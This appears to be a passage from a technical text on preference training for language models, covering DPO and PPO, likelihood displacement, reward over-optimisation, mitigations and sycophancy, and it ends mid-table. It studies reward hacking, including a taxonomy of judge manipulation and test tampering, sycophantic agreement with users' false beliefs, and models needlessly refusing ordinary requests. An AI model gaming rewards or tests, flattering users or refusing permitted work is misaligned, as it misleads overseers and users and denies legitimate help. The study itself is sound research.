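Developers can also calculate the reference model's probabilities for a fixed dataset in advance, so offline DPO needs only the policy in memory. In online DPO, the current policy writes new pairs of answers during training, and a reward model or AI judge usually labels them because people would be too slow. This brings back the reward model that DPO was designed to avoid.

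Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with offline DPO on five datasets, starting from the same 13-billion-parameter model. PPO scored higher on all five, by 0.7 points on average. It was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 points better at reasoning, perhaps because its models more often worked through problems in steps. It was 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. PPO was also 2.3 points better at safety on average, but this advantage came entirely from one dataset of Chatbot Arena votes. On the other four, the two methods' safety scores were within 0.7 points of each other.

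The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the same five datasets. The model had scored 56.8 before preference training, so training on the worst dataset lowered its score.

DPO training can also be unstable, despite its reputation for stability. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) often saw DPO runs diverge suddenly. Raising Adam's epsilon, a small constant in the optimiser, made this less frequent. When they trained with online DPO on mathematics, answers could collapse to very short lengths if they did not update the reference model during training.

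### Fresh answers or a fixed dataset

Lanchantin and colleagues tested how often the model that writes the answers needs updating. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and separately on chat prompts, where a reward model scored the answers. In offline DPO, the original model wrote all the answers. In the other runs, an updated copy replaced it every few steps. GPT-4o judged the answers on the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

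| Training | Update to the model writing answers | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both clearly beat offline DPO, so fresh answers seem to matter more than the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses. Semi-online training captured most of the benefit and let the team generate answers in large parallel batches. Updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating every step on mathematics, but was too unstable on chat.

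The size of the gap on chat should be treated with some caution. The runs used only 1,000 chat prompts and went through them every 32 steps. On each pass, the online runs trained on new answers while the offline run repeated old ones, so part of the gain may come from having more labelled answers, not just more recent ones. Answers also became longer in the online runs because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. The length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2 correct for some of this effect.

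*CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, compared preference pairs made from a model's own answers with pairs from another model. The nine-billion-parameter model EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on pairs from its own answers. The same procedure with pairs from aya-3B never gained it more than 1.7 points and often gained it nothing. Those pairs improved aya-3B itself in 11 of 14 settings, so they were useful for training, but they may have been too weak to teach a model three times the size.

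Online DPO also beat offline DPO for image generators in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026). It did better on all five measures, with win rates against the original model of 60–83%, compared with 57–73% for offline DPO. Supervised fine-tuning worked better offline, because the preferred images in the fixed dataset were better than those the model made during training. Imitation depends on the quality of the examples, and DPO also seems to depend on whether they resemble what the model produces.

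*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why on-policy data helps. It centres on coverage, or how well the sampled answers reveal the differences that matter for the best policy. Each round of training makes the next round's comparisons more informative. In the example with three answers, only 2% of pairs from the reference model compare C with something else, so C's reward is hard to learn. Once the policy gives C 12% of the time, that share rises to 21%.

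Kim and colleagues proved that on-policy DPO can need far fewer comparisons than any method limited to the original model's answers. Let C* be the number of comparisons that measures the difficulty of coverage, and ε the remaining error in the policy's parameters. On-policy DPO needs about C* × ln(1/ε) comparisons, while the limited methods need at least about C*/ε² in the worst case. For an error of 0.01, these are 4.6 C* and 10,000 C*, leaving out constant factors. The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that policies have a simple mathematical form, and that each batch is large enough. It also assumes a judge that remains accurate as the answers change, which a fixed reward model may not do.

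The same paper shows that a carefully designed mixture of answers, chosen before training, can provide this benefit without fresh data. It reaches the target in two rounds. Wu and colleagues asked whether online training must deliberately try answers that currently look poor. They proved that sampling from the current best estimate is enough, because the KL penalty keeps every answer possible. However, their guarantee contains a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.05, so the result offers little reassurance when the penalty is weak. Online training still depends on what the model produces, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes it as reshaping existing behaviour more than adding to it.

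Some strong models have done well without on-policy pairs. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that work on "delta learning" in 2025 found that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than which models wrote them. The Allen Institute for AI used this approach for Olmo 3, pairing answers from a 32-billion-parameter model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, because laboratories with enough engineers can get higher performance from other methods. Offline DPO is a sensible start for a small team with a fixed dataset. A team that already has a reliable reward model has good reason to generate new pairs at least every few steps.

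### When the preferred answer becomes less probable

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. Training can therefore widen that gap while making the chosen answer less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

If the dataset compares only A and B from the three earlier answers, and 73% of raters prefer B, then at β = 1 the loss is lowest when B is 1.13 times as probable as A. The exact solution, which gives A a probability of 0.41 and B 0.47, meets this condition, but so does a policy that gives A 0.0047, B 0.0053 and C 0.99. The loss is the same whether C is an excellent answer or nonsense that no rater has seen. PPO is less prone to this fault because the reward model scores C once the policy starts writing it.

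Most datasets have only one label per pair, which makes the problem worse. Because nobody is recorded as choosing the other answer, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so the loss provides no point at which to stop training.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked the process in GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. The figures are average log-probabilities of whole answers.

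| Pass through the data | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The chosen answers' log-probability fell by 61, which makes a typical one more than 10^26 times less probable. Developers normally use far fewer than a thousand passes, but the log-probability had already fallen by 33 after 100. *ACPO* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that process images and text. Under DPO, the chosen answers' implicit reward rose at first, then declined after about 1,000 steps.

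A fall in an answer's probability can be correct. With the original rewards and β = 0.4, the exact solution lowers B from 0.29 to 0.16 because probability moves to the better answer, C. Developers need to know where the probability went, but they cannot learn this from the pairs in a fixed dataset. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes two harmful patterns. In one, probability concentrates on answers the model already favoured, while both answers in the pair become less likely. In the other, training lowers the probability of already improbable answers much further than that of the rest.

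Researchers have proposed several kinds of remedy:

- Add a supervised fine-tuning term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer.
- Treat the two answers differently. *ACPO* holds the chosen answer's implicit reward steady and widens the gap mainly by lowering the rejected one's. *Gradient-Gated DPO* limits updates that would cause the harmful patterns.
- Aim for a gap of fixed size. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) penalises gaps that are too wide as well as too narrow.
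- Change the penalty. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance.
- Test each change before making it. The method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) tries small changes to the model's output layer and checks how they affect both answers' probabilities. It is meant for pairs with little difference between the answers, from which DPO learns poorly.

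These variants often improve benchmark scores only modestly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two methods share a solution only under certain conditions, and proposes a corrected loss. With this loss, Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from DPO's 24.6% to 25.2%, though the gain on the harder Arena-Hard was 3.7 points. Lambert thinks the base model and the data matter far more than these variants.

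Fresh data may remove much of the problem. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the chosen answers' probabilities did not fall substantially in their online and semi-online runs on mathematics, and that adding a supervised term did not help. Answers that become more likely under the policy appear in the next set of pairs, where bad ones can be marked as rejected.

### What to watch during a run

A run can appear to be going well while training the wrong behaviour. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Lambert warns of programming errors that produce no error message, such as crediting the reward to the padding after an answer instead of to the answer's last token. Developers should therefore read samples of the policy's answers throughout the run and track the following quantities.

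| Quantity | Warning sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and scores on outside tests | Reward rises while the other scores fall | Reward hacking or over-optimisation; check each part of the reward separately |
| KL divergence from the reference model | A sudden jump instead of a gradual rise | The updates are too large or β is too small |
| Clip fraction, the share of tokens affected by clipping (PPO and GRPO) | Above 50% | The policy is changing too fast |
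| Clip fraction when reusing answers | Always 0% | The updates are very small, or the program is comparing old probabilities with themselves |
| Value network's loss (PPO) | No fall | The advantages are unreliable |
| Spread of rewards among answers to one prompt | Close to zero | The prompt is too easy, too hard or badly scored, so the policy learns little from it |
| Entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens | A steep fall | The policy is settling on a few answers and will have fewer alternatives to learn from |
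| Answer length | Steady growth | The reward model may favour long answers |
| Answer length | Sudden collapse | Training has become unstable |
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers, tracked separately (DPO) | Both fall while the gap widens | Likelihood displacement; sample new answers to see what has replaced the chosen ones |
| Accuracy of implicit rewards on unseen pairs (DPO) | No improvement while the training loss falls | The policy is memorising the training pairs |

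## Knowing when more optimisation makes the model worse

Over-optimisation means training a policy past the point where its real quality starts to fall, even though its proxy reward keeps rising. Quality usually improves at first, because better answers tend to score higher. It then declines as the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones from the same task. An over-optimised policy earns high scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer measure what people want.

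Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### A large reward model in place of people

Finding the peak means measuring real quality at many points in many runs, which would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the six-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model instead of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy with PPO or best-of-n and scored the results with the gold model.

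Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold score, starting from zero. Two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

PPO: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it. This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.

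For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting level at d = 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance d corresponds to a number of samples n.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence in nats | d | Gain in real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
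| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

With these constants, 16 samples give about four-fifths of the possible gain, and losing all of it would take an impractical number of samples. PPO has no such practical limit, because every further training step can move the policy further from the initial model. Under the PPO formula, quality returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance from the initial model at which it peaks, whatever the constants.

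Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula cannot be right very close to the start of optimisation, because its slope there is infinite. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion parameters, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

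In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given divergence, but not the gold score, their measure of real quality. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings, so developers should test the penalty in their own setup before relying on it to do more than slow the run.

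The experiment also treats the gold model as correct, so it cannot detect cases where raters choose an answer that only looks good. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3 and may share mistakes, which could make the gap between a proxy and real people wider than the one measured.

### The same curve under DPO

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops widening the gap between two answers once the gap reaches a set size. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones.

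Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the PPO formula fitted them well. Runs with a weak penalty often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was less prone to the decline than the other two methods. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

The usual training statistics did little to show when further training was making the model worse. Within each model size, the accuracy of the implicit rewards was not visibly related to the win rate. The probability of the preferred answers fell throughout training, even while the summaries were improving.

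Rafailov and colleagues argue that the decline happens because the loss does not limit the probability of answers outside the preference pairs. The same weakness allows likelihood displacement. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved probability to these unseen answers.

### How far a given amount of data goes

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest possible gain in real quality grows roughly in proportion to

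√(min(ln M, K))

Their model treats training as a problem of selection. Each possible answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer picks M pairs without knowing the rewards, learns which answer wins each comparison, and then chooses a policy. Aouad and colleagues proved that its average gain over the starting policy is at most

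σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Both limits arise because extreme values are hard to find. M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of N independent draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. Picking the best of N answers also uses about ln N nats, so a budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K answers. The paper shows that a suitable choice of pairs can achieve a gain of this order, and that noisy labels following the Bradley–Terry model don't change the form of the law.

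Suppose a developer increases the data a hundredfold, from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000. Then ln M rises from 9.2 to 13.8, and its square root rises by about 22%. The ceiling on quality rises by the same proportion, but only if the KL budget grows to match. Doubling the original ceiling would take 10^16 comparisons. The gain is larger when little of the data is relevant to each prompt. If p is 1%, the full formula gives a 37% rise for the same increase in data.

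To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The data rule out rapid growth, but for this proxy they barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, which fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The advantage of √(ln M) was clearer for the two larger proxies.

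The 22% figure applies only to the theory, because the fitted curves also include a constant term. The theory assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, but the gold scores in the experiment were skewed towards low values. It also assumes that developers choose all the pairs in advance, so it does not cover fresh comparisons chosen to test what the policy has learned. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and did not train a policy in the experiment. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written. They added data by increasing the number of prompts from two to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of covering new subjects than about the effect of labelling more answers to the same prompts.

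Developers should not use ln M as a KL limit for PPO. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because some of the changes it makes have nothing to do with reward. ln M is still useful for showing that a bigger dataset supports only slightly more optimisation.

### Why the form of the errors matters

The data law explains why gains level off. Whether quality then falls depends on the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues discuss these using four variants of Goodhart's law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant set out in 2018:

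- Regressional: the proxy equals real quality plus random noise, so choosing high scores partly means choosing lucky ones.
- Extremal: a pattern that held in the training data fails at extremes. Longer answers may have been better up to a page but not up to ten.
- Causal: the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers are often long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
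- Adversarial: the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this, and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger ones.

Regressional error alone doesn't make quality fall. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, answers that score four points above the mean are only two points better in quality on average. Quality therefore keeps rising with the score, but half as fast. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline in quality mainly to extremal error.

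The size of the rarest errors also matters. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors make the proxy's scores heavy-tailed, some policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost zero KL divergence with no gain in real quality.

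Suppose the reference model's chance of writing an answer that scores above t is 1/t², so it writes one that scores above 10,000 once in 100 million tries. A policy that does so once in 1,000 tries, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises the average reward by about ten points or more, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only about 0.01 nats. With answers that score above a million, the same ten-point gain would require about 0.00015 nats. A KL limit therefore doesn't rule out such a policy, even though nearly all its answers are no better than the reference model's. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a ten-point gain would require at least 50 nats.

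Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty can raise real quality without limit if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Independence is doubtful, though, because a reward model that favours length makes systematic mistakes.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models for heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring nonsense found text so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring for those two models, but other sources of reward could still be heavy-tailed. The paper's theorem also shows only that a harmful policy exists, not that PPO would find it.

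Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer a broader account, the proxy compression hypothesis. It attributes reward hacking to three forces:

- Compression: the evaluator reduces many qualities, such as truth, tone and safety, to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can score the same.
- Amplification: optimisation pushes the policy towards whichever of the equally rewarded behaviours is easiest.
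- Co-adaptation: the policy and evaluator change in response to each other and may settle on shared blind spots.

Wang and colleagues then rank hacks by their target, from exploiting surface features such as length, to faking reasoning, to manipulating the judge, to tampering with the tests or tools. The scheme is useful for sorting known faults, but it is looser than the fitted laws and harder to test. The hypothesis is meant to explain why hacking gets worse as models get smarter, but Gao and colleagues saw no more over-optimisation in their larger policy than in their smaller one, and Rafailov and colleagues saw less in theirs. Both used small models by current standards, so neither result rules out adversarial behaviour in stronger ones.

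### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

One defence is to train several reward models and look for disagreement between them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores. Suppose three models give answer A scores of 2, 2 and 8, and answer B scores of 3, 3 and 3. A has the higher average, 4 to 3, so a single faulty model can still mislead the policy. The worst-case rule uses the lowest score, which puts B ahead by 3 to 2. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.2, A gets 2.4 and B stays at 3.

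Pessimistic rules help only if at least one model avoids the error. Models trained on the same comparisons may all overrate long answers, and their agreement then looks like confidence. Running several large models also takes a lot of compute, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a measure of uncertainty that needs less.

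The evidence for ensembles is mixed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that averaging 70-million-parameter reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one. With 160-million-parameter models, both averaging and the worst-case rule improved substantially. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents after discounting rewards on which models or annotators disagreed. Its tests used grid worlds, simulated robots and synthetic annotators, so they are weak evidence about language models.

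### Fresh labels

New comparisons of the policy's current answers can correct a reward model where the policy has begun to exploit it. If a run of total distance d is split into k equal stages, each with a new reward model, Gao and colleagues' PPO formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. Going from one stage to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. The prediction assumes the constants stay the same from stage to stage.

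Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds, each adding preferences on 1,000 prompts, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. In the first round, quality fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed above that level even at high divergence. Most methods improved little after the third round, though, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

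Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones, partly because it provided more data. Restarting each round from the SFT model was also much safer than continuing from the previous policy, because a badly over-optimised policy was hard to repair even with a better reward model. Its answers had become too uniform for training to find alternatives.

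These results are evidence against the idea that retraining an evaluator usually just replaces its old blind spots with new ones. But the gold model gave consistent labels throughout, whereas human raters may repeat the same mistake in every round.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping changes the scores before PPO uses them. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes Preference as Reward (PAR), which replaces an answer's score r with σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the score of an answer from the reference model. If r₀ is 1, a score of 2 becomes 0.73, a score of 4 becomes 0.95 and a score of 10 becomes 0.9999. The policy still has a strong incentive to beat the reference answer, but almost none to raise an already high score further.

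Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with each of several remedies, making one pass through the prompts each time. An AI judge compared the answers with those of the SFT model.

| Training | How it treats the reward | Win rate, corrected for length | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 50.0% | 899 |
| PPO | Uses the raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| PPO with clipping | Cuts off scores far from the running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
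| PPO with ODIN | Tries to separate length from quality | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| PPO with WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| PPO with min-max scaling | Rescales scores by the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PPO with PAR | Compares each score with reference answers | 70.8% | 1,207 |

ODIN, the remedy aimed at length, produced the longest answers. Clipping also failed, perhaps because its cut-off moves up as the policy's scores rise.

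The table overstates the benefit of shaping because it compares the models at a fixed point, after the raw-score run had collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best model saved during a run. Its main benefit is a longer period in which stopping gives a good result. Qwen3 4B did not collapse even without shaping. In a small human check, two of the researchers judged 200 examples and preferred the trained policy 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the AI judge's 68.5%.

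Bounding the reward for each answer also rules out the heavy-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues show that bounding only the average reward can make the problem worse. Once the average is high, the policy gains more by returning to the reference model than by improving its answers, and a few extreme scores can keep the average high.

### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping is the easiest remedy, but developers need a way to tell when real quality has peaked. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a proof that real quality under selection methods often rises to a single peak and then falls, and an algorithm for finding the "hacking threshold" where selection should stop. Fu and colleagues found that, with PAR, the point where the training reward levels off was a usable signal for when to stop. With raw scores, the reward may never level off.

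Lambert describes an older check by Anthropic, which split its preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. Anthropic trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to test it. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first stopped carrying over to the second. This check needs no new labels, but two reward models trained on halves of one dataset will share any bias in it. Asking people to compare saved versions of the policy from several points in the run is a better test, and it needs far fewer comparisons than training does.

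On this evidence, a developer should start by saving the model often and stopping early, then spend any labelling budget on the current policy's answers. Reward shaping is worth adding to a PPO run that tends to collapse. An ensemble of reward models makes sense mainly when its members are trained on different data or built from different base models, since otherwise they are likely to make the same mistakes.

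### How the fault shows in released models

Apart from flattery, the most familiar sign of over-optimisation is length. Gao and colleagues saw optimised InstructGPT policies write very long answers where a short one was preferable. Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models and those with a tighter KL limit relied more on length, perhaps because it is an easy feature to learn. Wang and colleagues grouped stock formatting and exaggerated politeness with length as surface features that happened to accompany good answers.

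The best-documented recent case is ChatGPT's overuse of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and employees and users noticed them before any standard test detected them.

OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per answer as the rest of ChatGPT did.

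The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion during training, although the reward applied only with those instructions. OpenAI also found many mentions in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Such data can include earlier models' answers, which can carry a habit into a new model after the original reward is gone. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4.

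OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction for Codex, its coding agent, instead. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and also covered raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI did not publish a curve of quality against reward, so the case shows a reward amplifying a quirk more clearly than it shows quality peaking and then declining. The case also doesn't show how much of the Nerdy reward came from human preferences.

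Needless refusals were the best-known complaint in 2023. A Llama 2 model would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, and Lambert gives the example of Claude 2.1 refusing a similar request about Python processes on a server. Users called this "too much RLHF". Lambert thinks the label is misleading, because the developers' data guidelines set the balance between safety and helpfulness, and system prompts and separate safety filters can also cause refusals. Needless refusals have become less prominent as developers have narrowed the range of harms they target and built tests for over-refusal. The usual fix is to change the training data. Lambert advises starting again from the base model where possible, because heavy post-training can make a model much harder to change.

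## Finding out whether the model pleases raters by misleading them

Raters can spot padding or an out-of-place mention of goblins once they know to look for it. They are less likely to notice that an answer is wrong when it tells them what they hoped to hear, or when they cannot check it. Researchers have mostly studied this problem as sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

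### Why raters reward agreement

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference data and found that raters favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite this result and suggest two reasons for it. A rater who doesn't share the user's belief may still choose the reply that seems kinder or saves the user embarrassment. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and think a reply that corrects it is wrong.

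If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, as when users vote on a chatbot's replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such labels produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters, but they did not test this.

### How training amplifies agreement

Preference training makes a trait more common when the reference model's answers with that trait tend to get higher reward than those without it. This follows from the exact solution to the training objective, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(wr) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and w is the weight on reward, equal to 1/β in the earlier notation.

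Suppose a user states something false. The reference model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time, and agreement earns one extra point of reward. If w is 1, training multiplies the weight of the agreeing answers by e, or 2.72, and their new share is

0.30 × 2.72 / (0.30 × 2.72 + 0.70) ≈ 0.54

A weak bias among raters can cause a large shift. If they choose the agreeing answer over the correction just 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives the agreeing answer an advantage of only 0.2 points. But at β = 0.1, a typical value, the exact solution raises agreement from 30% to 76%.

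Shapira and colleagues give the general rule. If the reference model agrees with probability p, training changes that probability by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(wr) over agreeing answers, m₀ is its average over corrections, and Z is its average over all answers. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the reference model nearly always does the same thing. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the one-point bonus at w = 1 would raise agreement to just 2.7%. A model that is already confident in the right answer is therefore less exposed.

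Average scores can wrongly predict how training will change agreement, because e^(wr) gives the most weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.25, and at w = 0.1 training reduces agreement from 30% to 29%. At w = 1, however, agreement rises to 57%. A test with weak optimisation can therefore miss an increase that stronger optimisation would cause. The same can happen when testing best-of-n with a small n, since a larger n favours higher-scoring answers.

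### How often reward models favour agreement

To see how common such rewards are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?".

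They then ran best-of-n on the same prompts. Increasing n made sycophantic answers more common where agreement had scored higher, and less common where corrections had. A PPO-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT version. The model wrote the scored answers under instructions to agree or disagree, so the 30–40% may not hold for answers it would give without those instructions. But the best-of-n runs used ordinary answers, and the scores still predicted whether sycophancy would increase or decrease.

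Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is ln(m₁/m₀) / w, or zero if that is negative. In the first example, the penalty is one point, which cancels the bonus and keeps agreement at 30%. They prove that training with this penalty gives the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF solution, among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model.

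The penalty only prevents an increase, so the original 30% remains. It also requires developers to know which training prompts contain false claims and to detect agreement reliably, even when a reply only hints at it. Training can exploit a faulty detector just as it exploits a faulty reward model. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. Limiting the penalty to false claims matters because Fein and colleagues' broader correction also removed agreement with users who were right.

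### Where sycophancy enters training

Preference training can only amplify habits that the reference model already has. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the origin of those habits in 13 open checkpoints, saved at stages from the base model to the released one. In the main experiments, they gave models of seven or eight billion parameters multiple-choice questions and compared the probability of each option with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B".

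Earlier studies had usually counted how often a model changed its answer, which depends both on how much the user's claim influences the model and on how strongly the model already favoured its own answer. Suppose one model considers the correct answer 20 times as probable as a wrong answer, B, another considers it five times as probable, and the user's claim raises the odds of B relative to the correct answer tenfold in both. Only the second model changes its answer, although the claim influenced both equally. Post-training increased the models' lead for their own answers, measured in log-odds, by a factor of about two to 20. Released models therefore changed their answers less often when a claim came with the question, even though the claim influenced them no less. The larger lead also makes their wrong answers harder to correct.

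With firmness taken into account, sycophancy separated into two behaviours with different origins.

| What the user does | Base models | Post-trained models |
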